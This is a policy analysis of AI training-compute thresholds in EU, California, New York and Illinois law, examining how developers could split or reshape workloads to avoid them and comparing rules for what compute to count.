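# Keeping AI compute thresholds effective when developers split or reshape their workloads

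## What compute thresholds do and how restructured workloads escape them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model or its developer. Training a model means using a very large body of data to adjust its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The arithmetic this requires is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip works. Once a model's training compute passes the threshold in a statute, its developer must meet requirements such as evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities, publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents.

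Current laws set compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A developer may stay below the threshold because its model is small, or because it has divided, relocated or relabelled the work so that no single piece looks large or some of it isn't counted. Workload restructuring means any such change, whatever the reason for it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One estimate starts from the model:

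training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the same factor of 6 for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

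The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another.

By the first formula, training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second formula gives the same total if the developer used 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 70 days (about 6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. This model would be over the European threshold and at about an eighth of the American one.

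In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, because a wide gap between them suggests that one is wrong. They concede that no standard method exists across different architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, each token passes through only part of the network, so multiplying by all the parameters overstates the compute.

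Different parties also know the inputs to the two formulas. The developer knows the parameters and tokens, while the data centre's owner knows the chips and hours without having to see anyone's code. But chips and hours are recorded for a job, and the statutory thresholds apply to a model. Much of the difficulty in enforcing thresholds is that an outsider who sees four jobs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each still has to work out whether they produced one model or four.

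### Why regulators count operations

Compute is easier to measure than danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, notes that every model needs compute to train, and that the amount is an objective number which a developer can estimate before training and an inspector can verify afterwards. Companies plan large purchases of chip time in advance, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run starts that a model will cross the threshold. Larger training runs also cost more. Seferis and Fist estimate that training a frontier model costs around $100 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

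California wrote much the same reasoning into law. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year. In each review, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Regulators care about capability and use compute as a proxy for it. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs are associated with better next-token prediction. Compute is a weaker guide to average scores across many tasks and a poor guide to performance on any single task. Skills can also appear abruptly. Models from the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Better methods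 also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and newer systems gain some of their ability from computation they perform while answering.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, not as a judgment of their risk. That seems the right way to read these laws. A filter can still work if it misclassifies some models near the threshold, but it works badly if developers can choose which side their models fall on.

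### The thresholds in law

Two thresholds are already in operation, and two more statutes take effect on January 1, 2027.

- In the European Union, Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the line at 10^25 FLOP of "cumulative" training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.
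- California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All developers of such models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The duty to publish a safety framework falls only on those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.
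- New York's RAISE Act has the same 10^26 line and the same revenue test. Its current wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the state's online code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date.
- Illinois adopted the 10^26 line in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Some duties begin in 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual audits.

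The three states define a frontier model in nearly identical words. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the result a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when it had covered very few models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, checked a public database at the end of 2024 and found no known model above 10^26 FLOP and around 20 above 10^25. It is uncertain whether Congress will replace the requirement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the form of any federal effort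 on AI was still unclear after the midterm elections.

### Four forms of restructuring

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold stays effective only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and the models developers can train below the threshold remain harmless. Restructuring workloads can undermine both conditions.

Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as a technique by which developers "split or modify compute workloads for the purpose of avoiding regulation". The term comes from finance, where people break one large transaction into several small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Seferis and Fist describe three forms: successive, parallel and disguised jobs.

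A developer can split training into successive jobs, each continuing from the partly trained model the previous job produced. Different jobs may run under different accounts or with different compute providers, the companies that rent out the hardware. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and economical approach, because the technical work stays almost the same and only the logistics change.

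Parallel jobs run at the same time, each training its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the copies periodically exchange updates. In ordinary training they do so after every step, and each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself contains, so developers put their chips in one place with very fast connections. Low-communication training reduces the need for this by making the exchanges less frequent. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut the traffic about 500-fold with similar results, but they used models of at most a billion parameters and four servers with eight chips each, orders of magnitude less than a frontier run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives another example, INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet with one synchronisation every 38 minutes. Parallel structuring of a frontier run depends on such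 methods working at that scale, which was unknown when Seferis and Fist wrote.

Developers can disguise a training job, without changing the training itself, so that it looks like inference (running a finished model to produce outputs) or a scientific simulation in the provider's measurements. Seferis and Fist argue that disguise can only add activity to a job, not reduce the operations that the training needs.

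On a plain reading of the statutes, dividing training into successive, parallel or disguised jobs does not lower the legal compute total. The EU counts cumulative compute, and the American states add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run. A developer that splits a 2 × 10^26 FLOP run into ten jobs has still trained a model above the threshold, and it breaks the law if it does not report it. Splitting only helps the developer hide the total from someone counting compute from outside.

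Moving work into categories that a rule does not count lowers the counted total. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques with this effect. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further. Model reuse uses an existing model to help train a new one. Model expansion enlarges an existing model instead of starting from scratch, and extra inference compute lets a model do more work on each answer. They estimate that reuse can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten, and expansion by 20 to 76%. Raising inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 usually allows about 100 times less training compute. They warn that these figures are rough because the underlying experiments had other purposes.

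Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, but the state laws now expressly include it. The state definitions do not mention the compute a model uses to answer users after release. Developers can substitute this compute for training compute, but they incur the extra expense with every answer, which makes the substitution less appealing for a model with millions of users.

A developer that relies on uncounted work may still be complying with the letter of the law. The difference between hiding a training run and choosing a technique that the statute leaves out is similar to the difference between tax evasion and tax avoidance. Erben and colleagues expect such avoidance to persist because every definition of cumulative compute gives developers an incentive to design models around it.

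### Ordinary reasons for the same patterns

Most restructuring probably has nothing to do with regulation. Developers save partly trained models and restart them after hardware failures, which produces a chain of successive jobs. They also buy capacity from more than one company. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that Anthropic had arrangements with both Amazon and Google. Low-communication training appeals to groups without access to a single large data centre. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the main training run, to improve the model's reasoning.

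Technical records look the same whether a developer split a workload to evade a threshold or for ordinary engineering reasons. A gap between two jobs could mean that an engineer was replacing a broken chip or that a lawyer had advised splitting the work. A regulator can avoid judging motive by adding up all the compute that went into a model. An honest developer then has to file only the reports it would have filed for a single run. Proving intent takes other evidence, such as contracts, internal messages and witnesses, and matters mainly if the law makes splitting itself an offence.

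### Whether structuring has happened

No case of deliberate compute structuring appears to have been publicly documented. Seferis and Fist work from threat models and report no incidents, and Pistillo and Villalobos discuss what developers could do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* finds that low-communication methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but describes the likelihood of anyone attempting it as uncertain.

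The lack of public cases is weak evidence that developers have not split or reshaped workloads to avoid the thresholds. The thresholds are new, the public would see little sign of avoidance if it succeeded, and none of the four statutes requires compute providers to add up a customer's jobs. A better reason to doubt that the practice is common is that developers currently gain little from it. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. New York caps its civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little compared with the cost of a $100 million training run. A company that disliked these duties could ignore them for less than it would cost to reorganise its training. Developers would have more to gain from avoiding a threshold if crossing it required a licence or was banned.

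The closest real example comes from export controls. Chinese AI companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that this remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models. On November 16 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a long-delayed rule in response. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. These companies were seeking chips they could not freely buy, not avoiding a training-compute threshold. Still, their use of foreign data centres suggests that developers may move their workloads when a compute rule restricts them.

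Responses to restructuring depend on what each form conceals. Some rely on aggregation, which means adding up separate jobs that may belong to one training effort, and on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider establishes who its customer is and who is behind it. When a developer's work goes uncounted under the rule, the developer may have nothing to hide, and the remedy is to change the rule.

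| Form of restructuring | What an outside count misses | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Successive jobs | Later jobs continue the training of the same model | Aggregation over time, with KYC checks to link a customer's accounts |
| Parallel jobs | Jobs running at the same time exchange updates to one model | Aggregation across accounts and providers, using data traffic between jobs; registration of large chip clusters |
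| Disguised jobs | The job is training | Workload classification from technical measurements; hardware attestation, a signed report from the chip |
| Uncounted work | Compute that adds capability but falls outside the legal total | Broader counting rules; revised thresholds; triggers based on a model's capabilities or a company's size |

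## What a threshold should count

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which of its developer's computations the rule counts. Developing a model involves a long main training run, several shorter rounds of further training, data generated by other models, and failed experiments. Each use of the model then takes more compute. If a rule leaves out some of this work, developers can do more of it without raising the legal total, but each kind of work it includes is one more thing for them to measure and document.

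### Four counting rules

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a broader rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. An annex lists what to include and exclude. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission relies on them when enforcing the Act, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

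Erben and colleagues propose an "inclusionary by default" rule, which counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters unless a clear criterion excludes it. In doubtful cases, computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. This test still excludes a good deal of computation, including most synthetic data generation.

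In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computing that a developer uses to develop a model, not just the final model's training. They would exempt free resources that others have published and work that does nothing except reduce risks to society. They criticize the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies. The Forum would count only end-to-end training, leave out abandoned branches and repeated calculations, and let the method vary with context. Casper and colleagues argue that these exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work from regulators. Erben and colleagues build on the same guidance, which they see as a useful baseline with industry support.

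California's SB 53 defines what counts in a single clause, which covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same words. This wording is clear about work done after the main run but much less clear about work done before it, such as producing the training data.

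### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for generating synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% over the EU threshold. The model exceeds the threshold only if all three count, because the total falls to 9 × 10^24 without the reinforcement learning and to 8 × 10^24 without the synthetic data.

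Under the Commission's guidelines they all count, provided that the synthetic data stay private. If the developer publishes the data, the total drops to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would also arrive at 8 × 10^24, because they leave out synthetic data that could be used to train other models. Casper and colleagues would arrive at 1.1 × 10^25 or more, because they would add failed experiments as well. The American threshold is ten times higher, so the comparable project is ten times larger, with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and reinforcement learning. Whether it crosses 10^26 depends on whether generating data is part of "the original training run", which the clause leaves unclear.

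The permitted measurement error is larger than the excess in this example. The European Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The second digit of a reported total therefore means little, and an honest report of 8.5 × 10^24 is compatible with a true total of 1.1 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would compare the threshold with an average of the hardware-based and model-based estimates, but their main text specifies the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean. They found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by that factor, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

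### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All four schemes count pre-training, the long run on a very large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. The Commission treats this run as the start of the model's lifecycle. Any later work on the model by the same company, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release. A company whose first estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model.

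The Commission and Erben and colleagues both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second each time the precision halves, but equal counting is sensible because models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions differ only marginally in capability. There is a small gap in the EU threshold, which refers to floating-point operations, while the state laws also cover integer operations. The difference would matter if developers began training large models mainly with integer arithmetic. For one related design, BitNet, which stores each parameter in a single bit, Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual factor of 6 operations per parameter and token could fall to 0.16. They reach that number by scaling for the energy saved rather than counting operations, so it seems a poor basis for a legal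 total.

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to research that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess of about 1% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, or 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP against roughly 3.8 × 10^25. Leaving out ordinary fine-tuning would barely change a total. The reason to include it is that a developer could otherwise label a second round of general training as fine-tuning, since fine-tuning and pre-training use the same operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect.

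Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a way to catch such retraining without counting every small adjustment. The United States would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They derived this figure from scaling experiments published in 2022. A model's prediction error in those experiments varied by about 1% by chance, so they treated 2% as the smallest improvement one can be confident is real. Under the scaling formula, a 2% improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute. They rounded this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

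Their cutoff would spare a lot of people. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But the cutoff is a weak guide to risk, because it marks the smallest detectable change in average prediction, and particular skills can change much faster. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Counting all fine-tuning wouldn't catch that case either, since an extra 2% rarely takes a model over a threshold. For a developer that already keeps records of its own jobs, the EU and state approach of counting all its fine-tuning is simpler and leaves less to argue about.

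Reinforcement learning affects the total more. The model makes attempts at a task, and training reinforces whatever earned a good score. The attempts can require far more computing than the parameter updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the work. The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens has the same weakness, because it covers only the tokens the model finally trains on.

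Erben and colleagues count the attempts because these depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training a different one. The Commission's general rule would also count them, and the state laws explicitly name reinforcement learning. However, to reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. DeepSeek's R1 spent about 20% of its compute on this later stage, right at that limit, so an exemption designed for minor items could let a developer omit most of a stage that has become important.

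Reinforcement learning often uses a second model to score the first model's attempts. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train this scorer. Erben and colleagues also leave it out if the scorer stays fixed, but they count the compute the scorer uses while scoring. They count both models if the two improve by training against each other. These auxiliary calculations can be tiny. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from AllenAI, Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

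### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In the worked example, this synthetic data accounts for 27% of the computing. The Commission counts the operations that produced it, including those used to generate samples the developer threw away. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

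Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can store the data and reuse it, even to train entirely different models, so they regard it as closer to an ordinary dataset than to a part of training. They also doubt that anyone could measure this compute consistently. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems whose developers have not disclosed their compute. Erben and colleagues also want to treat a company that generates data itself the same as one that buys the same data.

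These difficulties are real, but they mostly concern data a developer gets from outside. A developer that generates data on chips it owns or rents knows how long those chips ran. Leaving out the compute used to generate that data also creates a large gap, because a developer could shift a growing share of its computing into data generation without reducing the total. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation, which makes their recommendation hard to reconcile with the Act.

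The Commission's rule has its own gap. It exempts public data because developers may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text once it is on the open web, but the exemption also covers data that the developer published itself. Casper and colleagues foresaw this problem with open resources in general. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before the model's development began. For now, competition probably limits this problem, because a company that publishes its training data also gives it to its rivals.

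### Distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Training the teacher may have taken far more compute than training the student, so including that compute in the student's total can raise the total by a factor of ten or more.

When one model (the teacher) helps train another (the student), the European Commission counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private data for the student, but not the compute that trained the teacher. Erben and colleagues count the compute the teacher uses to give the student its probabilities for each possible next token, but not the compute it uses to generate text that other models could also use. Both methods can serve the same purpose, so Erben and colleagues' rule gives developers a reason to prefer text.

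Casper and colleagues would also count the teacher's training. They point to DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. V3 had learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose costs the company did not report, so the reported figure alone badly understates what it took to build V3.

The objection to counting a teacher's compute towards its students is that the same operations are counted more than once. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then ten students with 10^23 each. If each student inherits the teacher's total, the company has eleven models over the European threshold, although it used only 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the same operations towards two models isn't necessarily a mistake, since it only means that both have to meet the duties. But some of the students will be small and weak, and a regulator would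 have to spend time on each of them. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of similar models, which would avoid a separate review for every student.

If the rule ignores the teacher, however, a company can keep a powerful teacher to itself and sell only the student. In the EU, the teacher might still come under the Act. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Whether training a student for sale is such a process is an open and probably important question.

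Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways for thresholds to account for distillation and two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, trained models demonstrate a task to a student model that may later outperform them. Reincarnation uses earlier models to speed up reinforcement learning. The first proposal is to cover a new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if nobody outside the company has used the teacher. The second is to divide the threshold by ten for any model that relies on these techniques, which would lower it to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 FLOP in the United States.

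The factor of ten is a rough summary of very uneven results. In one dataset that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, or 2.5 times less. Another model, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than conventional training. Reincarnated models needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass them. The first proposal is easier to defend because it requires a regulator to establish one fact about the teacher, and not to convert one kind of training into another.

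### Merging and expanding models

Developers can also combine the parameters of several trained models into one. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the merged parameters, and it applies the same rule when a developer builds a new model from existing parameters. Erben and colleagues count a shared base model once, then add the compute used to specialise each version. This avoids counting the same pre-training again for each version.

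Erben and colleagues differ from the Commission on mixture-of-experts systems that a developer assembles from existing models. They would count the compute of the largest component instead of the sum. For ten models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, their rule gives 2 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, while the Commission's gives 2 × 10^25, well above it. They argue that such systems mostly draw on abilities their components already have, but they concede that their rule could hide compute and advise regulators to switch to a sum if developers exploit it. It would be safer to start with the sum and let the developer show that the combined model is no more capable than its parts, since the Act already allows a developer to contest its classification.

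Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues the training. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to half its normal level, or more cautiously to a fifth, to reflect the compute they estimate expansion saves. In one experiment they describe, the expanded model reached the usual performance with about 50% less compute. Training the original small model took only 1% of the total, so counting that compute in full would barely raise the total.

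The rest of the compute is missing because the developer never used it. A counting rule can add hidden work to the total, but not work that a better method made unnecessary. It also isn't obvious why a developer that saved half its compute through expansion should face a lower threshold than one that saved the same amount by cleaning its data. Such efficiency gains are a reason to revise the threshold for everyone.

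### Discarded runs and safety work

Before and during a large project, developers train many models that they never release. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train them if it contributed only knowledge, as when an experiment fails or leads to a more efficient technique. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, arguing that these do more to advance the field than to advance any individual model. Casper and colleagues disagree, arguing that developers train, test and retrain until they have what they want, or train several models and keep the best one, and that all of this is part of making the final product.

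The two views differ most when a developer completes five full training runs and releases the best result. The Commission's exemption for human learning suggests that four of the runs don't count. Its rule about synthetic data suggests that all five do, since it counts the rejected samples that a developer needed to select the good ones. The annex doesn't settle the case. The argument for counting all five seems better when the developer chooses among finished candidates, and weaker for small exploratory runs, which may inform a dozen later models. Somebody would have to divide the compute used in those runs among the later models, and there is no obvious right way to do it.

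Casper and colleagues also criticise the Forum for excluding recomputation. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The chips perform these extra operations, but the repetition doesn't improve the model. The Commission also excludes recomputation. The exclusion is a minor loophole at most, but a hardware-based estimate will be too high unless the developer corrects for it.

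Opinions also differ on whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold never discourages them. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a report that others could audit. Erben and colleagues oppose any special treatment for safety training, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which don't change the model, but not safety training as such. Since fine-tuning is usually a small part of the total compute, exempting safety training would rarely change whether a model is covered, and it would create many disputes about what counts as safety.

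| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risk | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, including the attempts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if reusable | Counts | Unclear |
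| Training of a teacher model | Excluded | Usually excluded | Counts, unless the teacher is free and open | Unclear |
| Merged models | Sum of their training | Shared base once, plus later specialisation | Counts, unless free and open | Probably a material modification |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Counts | Unclear |
| Answers to users after release | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |

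### When one company modifies another's model

The discussion so far has assumed that a single developer does all the work, but many companies start from a model that somebody else trained. The Act doesn't specify when such a company takes on a provider's duties, so the European Commission supplied a test. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

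The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Beyond one third, the Commission expects the modification to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. The modifier's duties usually cover only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

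If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of a legal threshold. The substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not, which is nearly always stricter than the true figure. A company that modified the model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP without knowing its size would become a provider at roughly a ninetieth of the compute it would take if the company knew. This is harsh on companies that can't find out, but it means nobody gains by staying ignorant.

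The rule works less well for a series of modifications. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Company B, acting independently, modifies it with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and company C modifies B's version with another 2 × 10^24. The total compute behind the final model is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If one company had done all the work, it would have had to notify the Commission. But B and C each used less than a quarter of the original compute, so neither becomes a provider under the one-third test, and A is not responsible for what the others did.

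The guidelines do not provide for adding these modifications together. The annex does count the compute used to train existing parameters that a developer builds into a model, which would bring the total to 1.3 × 10^25. But only a provider has to make that calculation, and neither modifier is a provider in this case.

It is also unclear which model counts as "the original model" when several developers modify a model in turn. Suppose that A trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, B modifies it with another 3 × 10^24, and C modifies B's version with another 2.5 × 10^24. B becomes a provider because it used half as much compute as A. C used 42% as much compute as A, but only 28% as much as A and B combined. C is therefore a provider if the original is A's model, but not if it is B's version. The final total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP has legal consequences for C only in the first case.

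The rules include some safeguards. If B and C act on A's behalf, their work belongs to A's model. When a consortium puts a jointly developed model on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. The one-third figure is only an indicator of the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. However, the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines presents the figure as a firmer cutoff, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its compute. All of these safeguards depend on the Commission noticing the model, whereas a threshold is meant to make the developer come forward.

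The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach one third, so long series of large modifications are unlikely for now. The gap would be easy to close. Pistillo and Villalobos already apply their 15% cutoff to fine-tuning "in the aggregate". The Commission could likewise compare the total compute of all modifications since the original pre-training run, whoever made them, with the compute of that run. The company whose modification took the total past one third would become the provider.

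The American clause has the opposite weakness, because it sets no minimum for a modification. Read literally, it could cover a small company that lightly fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 FLOP, because the original run counts towards the total. It also refers to modifications that "the developer" applies, so it is unclear whether C must include B's work. New York, California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, which would limit the practical burden on small companies, but regulators should clarify both points.

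### Capability bought at inference time

Existing rules count the inference used for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and, in the EU, for generating private text as training data. They don't count the inference used to answer users. At that stage, a developer can still improve the model's performance by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and selecting the best, without changing its parameters or adding to its training compute.

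Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. In a mathematics test they discuss, producing ten times as many answers improved results as much as using five times the training compute. In a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. For most other abilities, the benefit of more inference levels off much earlier.

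The experiments behind these estimates date from 2022 to 2024, before developers began training models specifically to reason at length. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had all released such models, but only DeepSeek had given details of its training methods or use of compute. Newer models may need more or less inference compute to replace a given amount of training compute than the estimates suggest, and outsiders have little basis for calculating how much.

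Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting inference into training compute. They estimate how much inference a model of a given size would normally use, then treat anything above that as if the developer had trained the model for longer. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If it uses 10^15 instead, they describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training. The model would then count as 10^26 FLOP and exceed the EU threshold. The increase from 10^11 to 10^15 is actually four orders of magnitude. The model would still exceed the threshold, because three orders would have been enough, but with this method an error of one order of magnitude in the inputs can determine whether a model is regulated.

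A more basic problem with the proposal is that inference compute varies from one request to the next, whereas training compute is a property of the model. A user may ask for a quick reply and later for a long calculation. Another company may run the same model with software that generates a thousand answers and checks each one. If the legal total included inference, it would change with how people ran the model, and the original developer might never learn that its model had crossed the threshold. Erben and colleagues leave inference out for roughly this reason, since the threshold applies to developers but others apply these techniques downstream.

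They take the same approach to ensembles, which send a question to several models and combine or choose among their answers. They don't add the members' compute because an ensemble changes no parameters. They argue that an ensemble is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members has them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the evidence on repeated sampling, in which choosing among many answers from one model produced gains equivalent to far more training.

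The extra cost of each answer limits the problem for a chatbot with millions of users, but it does less to limit the risks that led lawmakers to set thresholds. Someone looking for a weakness in a computer system may need only a few very good answers and be willing to pay for them.

Counting works less well for inference than for any other disputed item. A rule that leaves inference out can miss much of what a system can do, while one that includes it has to rely on an uncertain conversion and on choices people make after release. A better response is to test the model with the largest inference budget a serious user could afford, which measures capability directly instead of adjusting the FLOP total.

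### How broad the count should be

The main argument against a broad count of the compute used before release is the burden of keeping records. Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on large items, because detailed monitoring is expensive and could have side effects in the market. Casper and colleagues accept more paperwork in exchange for fewer loopholes. They would require an itemised report in which the developer explains every estimate and exemption, much as companies do in their financial accounts. A developer close to 10^25 FLOP should be able to list its large jobs and their chip-hours without much trouble, because it needs much of that information to pay its bills. Including every small experiment, however, would add a lot of work for little gain in accuracy.

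Work by outside suppliers is harder to count, because a developer that pays to generate training data with another company's model doesn't know how many operations each answer took. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price paid and the market cost of compute. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, since the developer knows what it spent even if the supplier won't disclose the FLOP. The Commission requires developers to count private synthetic data but gives no specific method for data they bought. A price-based estimate would be inexact, but without one, purchased work would count for less than the same work done in-house.

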